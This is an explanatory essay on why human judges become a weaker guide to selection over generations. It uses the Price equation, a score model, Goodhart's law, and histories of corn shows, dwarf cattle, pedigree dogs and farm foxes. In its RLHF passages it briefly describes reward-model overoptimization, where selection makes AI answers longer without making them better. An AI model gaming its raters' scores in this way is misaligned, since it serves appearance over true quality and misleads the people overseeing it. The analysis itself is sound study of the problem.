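# Why human judges become a worse guide to selection over successive generations

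## How selection by human judges works, and five ways it weakens

Selection by human judges is a way to improve things by having people choose which variants survive and multiply. A person keeps the dogs, drawings or computer programs that seem best from a set and discards the rest. Slightly altered copies of the survivors make up the next set, and the person chooses again. Breeders have shaped animals and plants this way for centuries. Programmers have applied the method to pictures and sounds since the 1980s, and AI developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

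Human judges can select good work without writing down what "good" means, so the method suits qualities that are hard to define. But every gain depends on what the judges can see and what they happen to want. Judges tire, they encounter work they cannot assess, and their tastes shift, so improvement can slow down or move to a different quality from the one first selected for.

### One round of choosing and copying

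*Genetic Images*, by the computer-graphics artist Karl Sims (1993), describes a museum installation in which visitors repeatedly selected pictures to produce new ones. A supercomputer drew 16 abstract pictures on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on floor sensors in front of the ones they liked best. The computer then replaced the other pictures with offspring of the chosen ones, which were copies and combinations of them with random alterations. Visitors could keep choosing for as long as they stayed.

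An equation set the colours of each picture. The computer altered the equations, and visitors chose among the resulting pictures without seeing the equations themselves. Over many rounds an equation could grow until, by Sims's account, a person would struggle to design or even understand it, but visitors could still steer the process through their choices. Picking one picture from 16 five times allows 16⁵ different sequences of choices, a little over a million, and people with different tastes usually finished with quite different pictures.

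In this loop, the visitor is the *human selector*, or judge, the person whose choices or ratings decide which variants the computer copies. The pressure on the floor sensors is the *fitness signal*, the information that determines which variants stay. One full round of drawing, judging and redrawing is a *generation*.

Two more terms need a different example, because a visitor to an art show can hardly be wrong about which picture they like. Suppose each of the 16 screens shows a small program for calculating drug doses, and a hospital manager picks among them after a short demonstration. The hospital wants a program that gets the dose right for every patient, including the unusual ones. That accuracy is the program's *true quality*, which is what the selection is meant to improve, whether or not the judge can see it. The manager will also respond to *appearance*, the features that raise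 a judge's rating without raising true quality, such as a clean layout and a reassuring summary line.

A computer can score thousands of variants against a formula, but often there is no formula, so a person has to judge them. *Evolving Line Drawings* (1993) describes a system by Caldwell and Johnston for finding a criminal suspect's face. A witness rates computer-made faces for likeness, and the program recombines and mutates them until one matches. Witnesses recognise faces very well but describe them badly, so the system relies only on recognition. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2002) surveyed the many programs of this kind and defined the field by its reliance on subjective human evaluation.

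Human judging also requires smaller populations. According to Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, programs that score their variants by formula usually keep populations of 100 to 1,000 or more. With a person judging, he used 20 to 40 and let only one or two reproduce. He explained that taste has no single best answer to search for and that a larger display would be impractical for the user. With so few variants reproducing, one careless choice can end a promising line.

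### The Price equation

A population can stop improving for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge. The standard tool for separating the two kinds of cause is an equation by George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, set out its first version. In words, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals a part due to selection plus a part due to transmission. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly shortened:

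$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a parent's value for the trait, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between that value and the average among the parent's offspring. The parent's relative fitness, $w$, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so $w$ averages 1 over all parents.

Each parent contributes offspring with an average value of $z + \Delta z$, in proportion to $w$, so the new average is $\mathrm{E}(wz) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$. Subtracting the old average, $\mathrm{E}(z)$, gives a change of $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$. Because $w$ averages 1, $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(z)$ is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, which measures the extent to which parents with more of the trait leave more offspring.

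When a judge keeps some variants and drops the rest, and those kept contribute equally to the next generation, the selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is the average score of the kept variants minus the average of all the variants. Suppose the 16 dosing programs average 50 points on a hidden test of accuracy, and the manager keeps four that average 58. With equal shares of the next generation, each of the four has a fitness of 4, the other twelve have 0, and the covariance is 58 − 50 = 8. Breeders call this difference the selection differential, and *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* explains the equivalence.

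The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, covers any change in score between a chosen parent and its copies. Suppose the random alterations break things more often than they fix them, and the average copy scores 8 points below its parent. The next generation then averages 50 again. If this repeats every generation, the programs will never improve, even though the manager chooses well each time.

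Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner copying five singers from the previous generation. The simulation tracked how intricate, or unpredictable, the songs were. In one version, singers of intricate songs had prestige and attracted more learners, so selection favoured intricacy in every generation. However, learners forgot some of the surprising turns and replaced them with more obvious ones. Songs grew steadily simpler because copying removed more intricacy than selection added. Nettle also simulated a population that preferred simple songs and copied them accurately, and one that chose its teachers at random but tended to simplify what it copied. The curves of the three populations look almost identical. A decline in quality therefore does not prove that the judges have failed. To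 find out, someone has to measure which variants the judges chose and how copying changed them.

Programmers who build such systems adjust the transmission term directly. Sims observed in his 1991 paper that large random changes to a picture's equation are less likely to be improvements, though the equations can't become more complex without them. He also recommended making mutations slightly more likely to shorten an equation than to lengthen it. Otherwise, the equations would drift towards long forms that are slow to compute, even if nobody selected for length.

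Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing by itself. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that this answer is essential for someone who hasn't learned the game, and that Price's equation likewise defines what selection is. Both are right, so a forecast also requires an account of how the judge arrives at a score.

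### A score made of quality, appearance and noise

A minimal account of that kind gives each variant the score

$$S = cQ + A + e$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $A$ is appearance and $e$ is judging noise: mood, fatigue, the order in which the variants came up. The number $c$ is how much of the quality the judge can see. At $c = 1$ a unit of quality moves the score as much as a unit of appearance; at $c = 0$ quality does not move it at all. Let $Q$ and $A$ vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and let both pass to the offspring intact. The transmission term is then zero, and everything that goes wrong goes wrong in the judging.

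Breeders calculate the *response to selection*, the change that selection causes in a trait's average over one generation, as intensity times accuracy times spread (Walsh, 2023, *Short-Term Selection Response*). Intensity measures how choosy the judge is. If scores are normally distributed, the top 20% average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only those gives an intensity of 1.40. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait. Spread is the standard deviation of the part of the trait that offspring inherit, which here is 1.

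The variance of the score is $c^2 + 1 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The gains per generation are then

$$\Delta Q = \frac{1.40\,c}{\sqrt{c^2 + 1 + \sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \Delta A = \frac{1.40}{\sqrt{c^2 + 1 + \sigma^2}}$$

The baseline judge sees quality fully ($c = 1$) and has a noise variance of 2. The score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so quality and appearance each gain 1.40 ÷ 2 = 0.70. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

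| Judge | $c$ | Noise variance | Gain in quality | Gain in appearance | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, moderately noisy | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Competent, very noisy | 1 | 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Sees a quarter of the quality | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Sees a quarter, no noise at all | 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 1.44 |

Noise reduces the gains in quality and appearance by the same proportion. Raising the noise variance from 2 to 7 cuts both by a third, because the noise appears in the same denominator for both. The ratio of quality gain to appearance gain is always $c$ to 1, so a loss of competence shifts selection toward appearance. When $c$ drops to a quarter, appearance gains four times as much as quality, however consistent the judge is, and it gains faster than it did under the competent judge.

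The two faults need different remedies. Averaging the scores of several independent judges reduces the noise because their errors partly cancel. If seven judges each have a noise variance of 7, their average score has a noise variance of 1. But averaging does not raise $c$ if all the judges miss the same things. Even without noise, selection by judges who see a quarter of the quality raises it by 0.34 in a generation, compared with 0.47 for a very noisy but competent judge.

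It is hard to tell from the ratings alone which fault is present. Scores rise by 0.93 a generation under the very noisy judge and by 0.85 under the quality-blind judge, but quality rises more than twice as fast under the noisy judge.

These figures describe only the first generation. The variants that survive selection are more alike than the group they came from. In the opening case, the variance of quality falls from 1 to about 0.80 among the survivors. Quality and appearance were unrelated at the start, but they are negatively related among the survivors, because a variant that was poor in one could survive only by being strong in the other. If the survivors are copied without any added variation, the same judge under the same conditions improves quality by roughly 0.48 in the second generation. This drop from the first generation's gain is about as large as the drop caused by raising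 the noise to 7.

Walsh makes the same point about plant breeding. When breeders propagate the best clones, the first response to selection is larger than ordinary crossing would give, but later responses shrink because so little variation is left. A program that keeps one or two pictures out of 20 or 40 has a similar problem, and it needs mutation to restore the variation, but mutation causes the transmission losses.

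### Five failures

Given the loop and the score model, the fitness signal from human judges can become less reliable over generations in five ways.

1. Noise: a tired or distracted judge scores the same variant differently on different occasions, so luck decides more of the choices.
2. Differences too small to see: the variants come to resemble one another so closely that the judge picks almost at random among them.
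3. The competence limit: the work passes the level above which the judge can no longer tell better from worse, and $c$ falls towards zero.
4. Correlated traits: a feature that nobody chose spreads because it comes along with one that somebody did.
5. Tastes that move with the product: what the judges see in one generation changes what they want in the next.

Small differences and noise each make the other more harmful to selection. Halving the spread of both quality and appearance in the opening case, with the noise unchanged, cuts the gain in quality from 0.70 to 0.22, even though the judge is as careful as before. Real judges may do worse still, because people often cannot perceive very small differences, whereas in the model every difference has some effect.

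The competence limit is the reason to think about generations rather than single decisions. The model treats $c$ as a constant, but a judge's grasp depends on what is being judged. The hospital manager may spot a crude dosing error and miss a subtle one. If selection removes the crude errors first, a judge who began with a $c$ near 1 then faces only the errors for which $c$ is low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes a general form of the problem, in which a stand-in measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but strong selection pushes the population out of that range to where the measure no longer tracks the goal. According to the essay, this is harder to anticipate than an imperfect correlation, since the measure works well until the population leaves the ordinary range.

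Selection can lower quality when quality and appearance are negatively correlated. Neither noise nor a low $c$ does this in the basic model. The worked example assumed that the two traits vary independently. Suppose instead that their correlation is −0.5, because effort spent on polish is taken from substance. A judge who sees quality fully still improves it by 0.40 a generation. With a judge at $c = 0.25$, quality falls by 0.21 and appearance gains 0.73, while the average score keeps rising. With both variances at 1, quality declines whenever the negative correlation is larger in magnitude than $c$.

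A change of this kind in a trait nobody selected is called a *correlated response*, and it depends on what the offspring inherit. In lecture notes, Orive (2018) warns students not to confuse the association seen among individuals with the association in their genes. If a farmer's biggest animals have glossy coats only because they graze the best field, choosing glossy coats will not breed bigger animals. A similar problem can arise with written answers from AI models, where no genes are involved. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be longer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a scoring model that has learned to favour longer answers. Selecting by its scores would then make answers longer without making them better.

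Changing tastes violate another assumption of the formula, that the judge's weights stay the same from one generation to the next. If people who have seen many ornate variants start to find plain ones dull, the weight on appearance rises because the variants have become more ornate. A judge who is competent and consistent on any given day may still steer the population somewhere nobody would have asked for at the outset.

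### Goodhart's law, and how hard to select

The popular version of Goodhart's law, which is named for a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A judge's score is such a measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists tuning a system towards its raters' preferences among the practices that weaken the link between a score and the ability it is meant to measure.

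How much the link weakens depends on how often extreme cases occur. With the normal distributions of the worked example, a variant that scores higher always has a higher expected quality, provided $c$ is above zero and quality and appearance are independent. Stricter selection then helps. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 20% raises the intensity from 1.40 to 2.67 and nearly doubles both gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a similar result for a normally distributed goal that varies more than the error in its measure. In this case, which they call benign, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers approaches zero as the cutoff rises, but the goal keeps increasing.

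When errors are heavy-tailed, by contrast, an extreme score points to an extreme error far more often than to extreme quality. Such errors are usually modest but occasionally enormous, as when a variant happens to have exactly what dazzles a particular judge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the bar for selection rises, so a judge who keeps only the very best-looking variants can expect them to be close to the worst.

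## Animals and plants bred by eye, from 1859

Charles Darwin opened his argument for natural selection with farm animals and pigeons, because anyone could see how far breeders had changed them. But *On the Origin of Species* (Darwin, 1859) argued that people can hardly select any change of structure unless it shows on the outside, and that they rarely care about internal changes anyway. "Man can act only on external and visible characters", Darwin wrote, while nature acts on "the whole machinery of life". An animal with a weak heart, for example, tends to die early whether or not anyone can see the weakness. Darwin also argued that people select for their own good, while natural selection works for the good of the animal.

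Breeders could also change a breed without meaning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection, in which people simply breed from their best animals, and distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite aim. He gave the example of two flocks of Leicester sheep that had been bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Neither owner had tried to create anything new, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties. Slightly different ideas of a good sheep could have caused this, as could chance.

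### Prize ears and the yield trials

In the early 1900s, American agricultural colleges taught farmers to choose seed corn by its looks. The best-known teacher was Perry Holden of Iowa State College. His lecture trains of 1904 and 1905 drew a total attendance of 127,763, according to *Early Iowa Corn Yield Tests and Related Later Programs* (1962) by Martin Mosher, who was one of the lecturers. Much of the teaching was sound advice on how to test whether seed would sprout.

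Farmers brought their finest ears to corn shows, where judges ranked them against an ideal. The ideal covered the length of the ear and the size and denting of the kernels. *Comment*, Marcus's essay on Iowa corn breeding, notes that it even covered the ear's "cheerfulness". The ideal had some basis, since a large, cylindrical ear with deep kernels and well-filled ends holds the most grain, and breeders expected its offspring to resemble it. Holden wrote in 1910 that the best ear is the one that gives the greatest profit per acre when planted, year after year, and that a show would do harm if it rewarded inferior corn for "some fancy points".

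Henry A. Wallace, who later founded a seed company and became US secretary of agriculture, tested the method as a teenager in 1904. According to Marcus, he planted thirty-three of the finest ears he could find, each in its own row, and the yields differed enormously, with some rows almost barren. Murray and Beneke write instead that he compared selected ears with ordinary ones and found no discernible difference. Either way, a single plot proves little, but experiment stations soon ran much larger trials.

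Williams and Welton compared contrasting types of corn ears in Ohio for up to ten years. Olson, Bull and Hayes summarised the results in *Ear Type Selection and Yield in Corn* (1918).

| Types compared | Years | Higher-yielding type | Margin (bushels per acre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short ears | 10 | Long | 1.39 |
| Cylindrical and tapering ears | 9 | Tapering | 1.65 |
| Rough and smooth kernels | 7 | Smooth | 1.76 |
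| High and low share of grain in the ear | 6 | Low | 0.42 |
| Heavy and light ears | 3 | Heavy | 2.08 |

Williams and Welton thought that identical seed could have produced a yield gap as large as the one between long and short ears. They thought only the advantage of heavy ears was real. The shows favoured cylindrical ears, rough kernels and a high share of grain, but all three types yielded slightly less than their opposites.

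Olson and colleagues tested the scorecard as a whole. Over eight seasons in Minnesota, they planted 314 scored ears of one variety, each in its own row, and compared each ear's score with its row's yield. The correlation was 0.119. If a farmer keeps the top 20% of ears by score, a selection intensity of 1.40, yield should rise by 1.40 × 0.119 = 0.17 standard deviations. In these trials a standard deviation was about 8.7% of the average yield, so the expected gain is about 1.4%, or less than one bushel on a crop of 57 bushels.

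That figure may understate the value of the scorecard. The breeders had taken ears from their highest-yielding rows, chosen among them by inspection and planted the best scorers. Very poor ears were therefore never compared, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But when Pearl and Surface, in Maine, had compared five excellent ears of sweet corn with five very inferior ones, the yields differed by only 1.1 bushels an acre. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, concluded that neither a show judge nor a farmer could pick high-yielding seed ears by their appearance.

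Mosher ran a three-year trial of seed corn from 120 farmers in Woodford County, Illinois, and picked out the ten samples closest to the old show type. They yielded an average of 2.4 bushels an acre less than the whole group. The lowest-yielding sample of all 120 was the only one from Illinois to win a prize in its class at the 1920 International Grain and Hay Show, and the same farmer's corn won again in 1921.

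Mosher also picked ten samples of a "utility" type, for which Illinois had a different scorecard. These averaged 3.3 bushels above the group, and all ten ranked among the top 21. So an experienced judge could pick out high-yielding corn by eye after yield trials had shown what it looked like. But Mosher had run the trial himself and may have known the yields when he sorted the samples, which would make the utility scorecard look better than it was.

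The failure was partly due to the genetics of corn. Wind carries the pollen, so a farmer who picks a fine ear knows nothing about its male parent, and growing conditions also affect how an ear looks. Olson and colleagues pointed out that these handicaps could not account for failure over many years, because continued selection of fine ears should still have raised yields unless fine ears came with some undesirable trait of the plant. In the score model, the corn judges had a $c$ close to zero, so adding more judges would not have helped.

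Iowa set up county trials to demonstrate the value of Holden's method, but over seven years the best-yielding corn failed to match his criteria. Holden did not give up the method. According to Marcus, Holden revised the scorecard to focus on kernels from the middle of the ear and blamed show judges for not following his guidelines.

### Compact cattle and the dwarf gene

Cattle judging did more harm than corn judging, which mostly failed to improve yield, because it helped to spread a serious defect. *North American Beef Breeding and the Modernization of the International Cattle Breeding* (Derry, 2022) traces the defect to a fashion for short, blocky animals that took hold in North American show rings between the 1920s and the 1950s. Agricultural colleges taught that compact cattle were good beef animals, judges consistently rewarded them, and show results strongly influenced what commercial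 ranchers bred.

By the 1950s many herds were producing "snorter" dwarfs, calves that often died early. A calf is a dwarf only if it inherits the gene from both parents. But carriers, which have one copy, as a group had shorter legs and matured earlier than other cattle, and judges were looking for those features. In *Inheritance of bovine dwarfism and the detection of heterozygotes*, Stratton, Gregory and colleagues (1953) concluded that breeders "definitely, though unconsciously" favoured carriers when they chose sires.

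The harm is delayed. A carrier bull mated to cows without the gene produces no dwarfs, but half its calves are carriers. If the owner then mates the bull to its daughters to preserve the winning type, one calf in eight will be a dwarf.

Show judges claimed they could recognise carriers of the dwarfism gene, but Derry reports research suggesting they were right only half the time. They could still have spread the gene, because a difference too small to identify one animal can matter over thousands of choices. Suppose carriers are shorter than other cattle by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. In a herd with equal numbers of both, someone guessing from height alone would be right at most 54% of the time. Yet a height limit that admitted 20% of non-carriers would admit 26% of carriers. If carriers kept that advantage in every generation, dwarfs never bred and the survivors mated at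 random, a rare gene would spread until about 31% of calves were carriers and 3.6% were dwarfs. At that point, the loss of dwarfs would remove copies of the gene as fast as the judges' choices added them.

A 1956 survey estimated that the United States had about 50,000 dwarf-producing Herefords. According to the American Angus Association, the appeal of small, compact cattle weakened support for eliminating dwarfism. Derry describes breeders who altered pedigrees to hide a connection with a suspect herd, and a group that asked the association to stop its research. Hereford breeders were harsher and destroyed whole lines that might have contained carriers. By 1970 the defect had almost vanished from the breed.

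The US Department of Agriculture had kept a herd of lanky, angular Herefords throughout these years. According to its Agricultural Research Service, the beef industry had little interest in them until it faced dwarfism and needed faster-growing cattle.

Researchers disagreed about whether a better observer could have detected carriers. Stratton and colleagues reported that measurements of the head profile separated carriers from normal animals with high accuracy, while Derry concluded that appearance was never a reliable guide. In either case, the judges could see compactness well but were wrong about its value, and because the inheritance was recessive, they could not see their mistake for a generation or more.

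### Traits that come along unchosen

Dwarfism spread as a correlated response. Breeders calculate the size of such a response with the formula

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y$$

Here $X$ is the trait that judges select and $Y$ is the other trait. The intensity of selection is $i$, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ in the parents' generation. The terms $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, where heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The genetic correlation, $r_A$, measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

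Suppose judges select corn for the form of the ear, with a heritability of 0.36, and the farmer cares about yield, with a heritability of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 10 bushels. Let the genetic correlation be −0.3. If judges keep the top 20% of ears, the change in yield is

$$1.40 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (-0.3) \times 10 = -1.0$$

bushels per generation. Meanwhile the form of the ears improves by half a standard deviation, so the judges see steady progress. Selecting directly on the yield of each plant would have gained 1.40 × 0.16 × 10 = 2.2 bushels.

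Under the formula, selecting by eye can work better than selecting directly for the trait a breeder wants, if the visible trait is more heritable and the genetic correlation between the two is high. With $r_A$ at 0.8 in the same example, choosing by form would raise yield by 2.7 bushels, more than direct selection would. The corn trials matter because breeders had assumed a strong positive correlation for years before anyone measured it.

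Wallace suspected a correlated response in show corn. In a 1919 article quoted in Brown's *H. A. Wallace and the Development of Hybrid Corn*, he argued that the shows had reduced the share of flint corn, a hard-kernelled type, in the ancestry of popular varieties. He thought the result was prettier corn that yielded slightly more in long seasons, but that far more of the crop stayed soft in short ones.

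Two traits can be genetically correlated because one gene affects both (pleiotropy), or because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together. Breeders can eventually separate neighbouring genes by crossing, but they cannot separate the effects of a single gene this way.

Tomatoes have a gene of the first kind. Growers favoured fruit that stays an even pale green before it ripens, without the dark shoulders of older varieties. This colour comes from a mutation called *uniform ripening*. *Progress on Understanding Transcriptional Regulation of Chloroplast Development in Fleshy Fruit* explains that the normal gene produces GLK2, a protein that promotes the development of chloroplasts, the green structures that carry out photosynthesis. Raising the gene's activity gives dark green fruit with more and larger chloroplasts. Chloroplasts make sugar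 and store starch that turns to sugar as the fruit ripens, so their number affects how sweet the ripe tomato is, according to *Transcriptional control of tomato fruit development and ripening*.

So breeders who chose evenly coloured fruit also chose fruit that could make less sugar. Leaves supply sugar too, which limits the loss. The breeders had judged the colour correctly, but they couldn't tell from an unripe tomato's colour how the ripe one would taste.

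In pedigree dogs, part of the problem is the written standard, which describes the appearance judges should reward. *You could get the best of both breeds*, a study of British attitudes to crossbreeding, describes how people selected for short muzzles and exaggerated them over years of inbreeding. It cites extensive evidence linking this head shape to severe breathing and eye disorders, among others. For French bulldogs, *Ethical Concerns about Fashionable Dog Breeding* lists obstructed airways, difficult births and corneal ulcers. When a standard rewards a short muzzle, a judge who applies it more accurately will do more damage. Darwin's remark about whose good a breeder serves also applies to dog shows, because the dog's breathing suffers for a look its owner wants.

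Other disorders have little to do with the standard. *The challenges of pedigree dog health* counts 396 disorders in pedigree dogs with a known or suspected genetic cause. Many breeds have closed stud books, which admit only the offspring of registered dogs. This reduces genetic diversity and makes it more likely that both parents carry the same harmful gene. Rewriting a standard could lengthen muzzles, but breeders would need to bring in unrelated dogs to restore diversity.

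Vets warned of the problem long before the public did. The British Small Animal Veterinary Association named 13 conditions of concern in 1963. A BBC documentary on the subject came out in 2008, and three major British reports followed.

### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began testing whether selecting animals for tameness would also change other traits. His team bred silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, and tested hundreds of them for friendliness towards people. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, reports that over 60 years the foxes developed physical changes like those in dogs and much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

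Many biologists took this as evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that come with tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* lists pale patches, floppy ears, curly tails and more juvenile faces among these traits. If this interpretation is right, the experiment is a very clear case of correlated response, because the selectors chose on behaviour alone.

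In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where people had already bred them on fur farms. ScienceAlert reported evidence that Canadian farmers sought unusual coats, including white spotting, which might fetch higher prices. A trait already present in the founders can become common in a small breeding group by chance, or because a few of the tamest foxes happen to carry it. Its spread would then not be evidence of a general link with tameness.

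Skull measurements support part of the challenge. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared wild foxes, farm foxes not selected for tameness, and foxes from the tame line. Wild foxes differed from both farmed groups more than the farmed groups differed from each other, so much of the change in skull shape seems to have come before Belyaev's selection. But the two farmed groups also differed significantly, and on the main measure of shape the unselected foxes lay between the wild and the tame ones. The study reduces how much of the change can be attributed to selection for tameness, but its samples were small and it does not rule out an effect.

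Critics objected to Lord and colleagues' wider conclusion. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) argued that their criteria were too strict, excluding features nearly universal among domestic animals, and that a small core of shared traits remains, but agreed that there is little evidence for pleiotropy as the cause. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also faulted Lord and colleagues' evaluation of the syndrome. An earlier survey, *The taming of the neural crest*, had found the full set of traits in dogs and something similar in foxes, but only some of the traits in most other domesticated mammals.

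Biologists have also proposed rival causes for the traits that domesticated animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes these to changes in reproduction under domestication. Belyaev's selectors looked for tameness and got tame foxes, so the open question is about genetics. A similar question has lately come up for language models trained on human preferences.

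### A century of selection on measured oil

In 1896 breeders in Illinois began selecting corn for the oil and protein content of its kernels, choosing the parents by measurement. They bred separate high and low lines for each trait from a single population. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reported that after 17 years protein had risen from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high line and fallen to 7.71% in the low line. After 100 generations the high-protein line had reached 32% and the low-protein line 4%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Oil, which began at 4–6%, had reached 20% in the high line and 1% in the low line.

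The corn lines selected for low oil and low protein eventually stopped changing. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to measurement limits for oil and physiological limits for protein. The high lines kept responding for over 100 generations, though breeders introduced no new plants. When the experimenters reversed selection in the low lines after 48 generations, the corn responded rapidly, so plenty of inherited variation remained.

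The large number of genes involved helps to explain this. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil between the high and low lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. If only a few genes had been involved, selection would soon have used up the variation among the plants. New mutations may also have added variation.

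The Illinois result makes it hard to blame the corn shows' failure on a lack of genetic variation. The Illinois breeders and the show judges worked with the same species in the same part of the country at the same time, but the breeders selected by a chemical test of the trait they wanted, while the judges selected by appearance. The comparison is imperfect because growing conditions affect yield more than oil. But yield also improved when breeders measured it. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes trials that grew old and new American varieties side by side from stored seed. Yield rose by about 1% for each later year of introduction over the 70 years from 1930, during which hybrid corn also replaced the older varieties.

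Selection by measurement can also miss its target. In the work on transgene activity, breeders tried to raise the activity of a gene inserted into corn, but ended up selecting for one of the plant's own genes. That gene had the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active. A laboratory reading can therefore mislead breeders as appearance can, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

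### What breeders changed

Corn breeders shifted from judging corn at shows to testing it in the field. From 1913 to 1915 Mosher grew seed from farmers in Clinton County, Iowa, at a central site and measured the yields. He then recommended the best strain, and Marcus reports that roughly 80% of the county's farmers had adopted it by the early 1920s. A statewide yield test began in 1920. By 1926 hybrids, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, had done so well in it that the organisers gave them a separate class.

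Wallace's seed company went further during the Depression, with an offer that did not require farmers to judge the seed at all. According to Brown, farmers who took it paid for hybrid seed only after the harvest, and only if the extra crop was worth at least twice the price of the seed.

A progeny test judges a parent by its offspring. The Minnesota trials did this by giving each ear its own row. If a trait has a heritability of 0.16, an animal's own record predicts its breeding value with an accuracy of 0.40. Averaging the records of 50 offspring from different mothers raises the accuracy to 0.82, because differences in feed, weather and mothers partly cancel out.

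Progeny tests can also expose a hidden gene. A bull that carries the dwarf gene has a three-in-four chance of a normal calf each time he mates with a carrier cow. His chance of producing 16 normal calves in a row with such cows is 0.75¹⁶, or 1%. The tests are slow, because the breeder has to wait for the calves before deciding about the bull. The American Angus Association's research committee recommended them in 1958, but according to Derry most breeders preferred to avoid suspect lines.

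Breeders can also combine several measurements in a selection index, which is a weighted sum, like a scorecard. An index takes its weights from the measured variances and correlations, so each weight depends on how well the trait predicts the breeder's goal when the other traits are already known. The Minnesota scorecard, by contrast, awarded 15 points out of 100 for "variety character", which had a correlation of only 0.033 with yield.

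In the earlier example of ear form and yield, suppose the two traits are uncorrelated among the plants as the breeder sees them, though their genetic correlation is still −0.3. The best index for raising yield is then

$$I = 0.16 \times \text{yield} - 0.72 \times \text{form}$$

with yield in bushels and form in standard deviations. A handsome ear counts against its plant. Selecting the top 20% on this index raises yield by 2.5 bushels a generation, compared with 2.2 for yield alone.

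People using an index must still decide which traits count and how much each is worth, and beef breeders' preferences changed greatly over time. After the dwarfism crisis, judges turned to taller, leaner cattle, and they favoured ever larger animals until the late 1980s. Derry reports that show cattle of the 1950s often scored below 1 on a skeletal size scale that runs from 1 to 11, while the winners averaged 10 or more by 1990.

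## Runaway sexual selection, from 1871

Cattle judges in the 1950s and the 1980s wanted opposite kinds of animal, and both times the herds changed to match. But calves could not inherit the judges' tastes. When animals choose their own mates, a female's offspring can inherit both her preference and the trait she chose. The preference and the trait may then strengthen each other, a process called *runaway selection*.

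### Darwin's puzzle and Fisher's answer

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin tried to explain why males of many species carry ornaments that seem to hinder survival, such as the peacock's train. He proposed that males compete for mates, some by fighting and some by being attractive. But he could not explain why females are attracted to ornaments. A female who picks a male with a cumbersome tail burdens her sons with it, so natural selection ought to favour females who don't care about tails.

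Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was among the critics. *Sexual Selection and Speciation* (Grether and Hopkins, 2024) reports that biologists long preferred to see ornaments as marks that prevent closely related species from interbreeding.

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher answered the puzzle in 1915, and more fully in 1930, by treating the females' taste as a trait that evolves like any other. Suppose that males with slightly longer tails fly better. Females who prefer them have healthier offspring, so the preference spreads. Once it is common, a long tail brings a male extra matings as well as better flight. Tails can then grow past the best length for flying, because the extra matings make up for the lost agility.

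By this stage the preference no longer helps anyone survive, but a female who ignored it would do no better, because her sons would fly well but attract few mates. The offspring of a choosy mother and a long-tailed father tend to inherit genes for both the preference and the tail. When a long-tailed son wins extra matings, he also spreads the genes for his mother's preference. Fisher concluded that, without checks, the speed of development would be proportional to the development already attained, so growth would be exponential. He expected it to stop when the ornament harmed survival too much.

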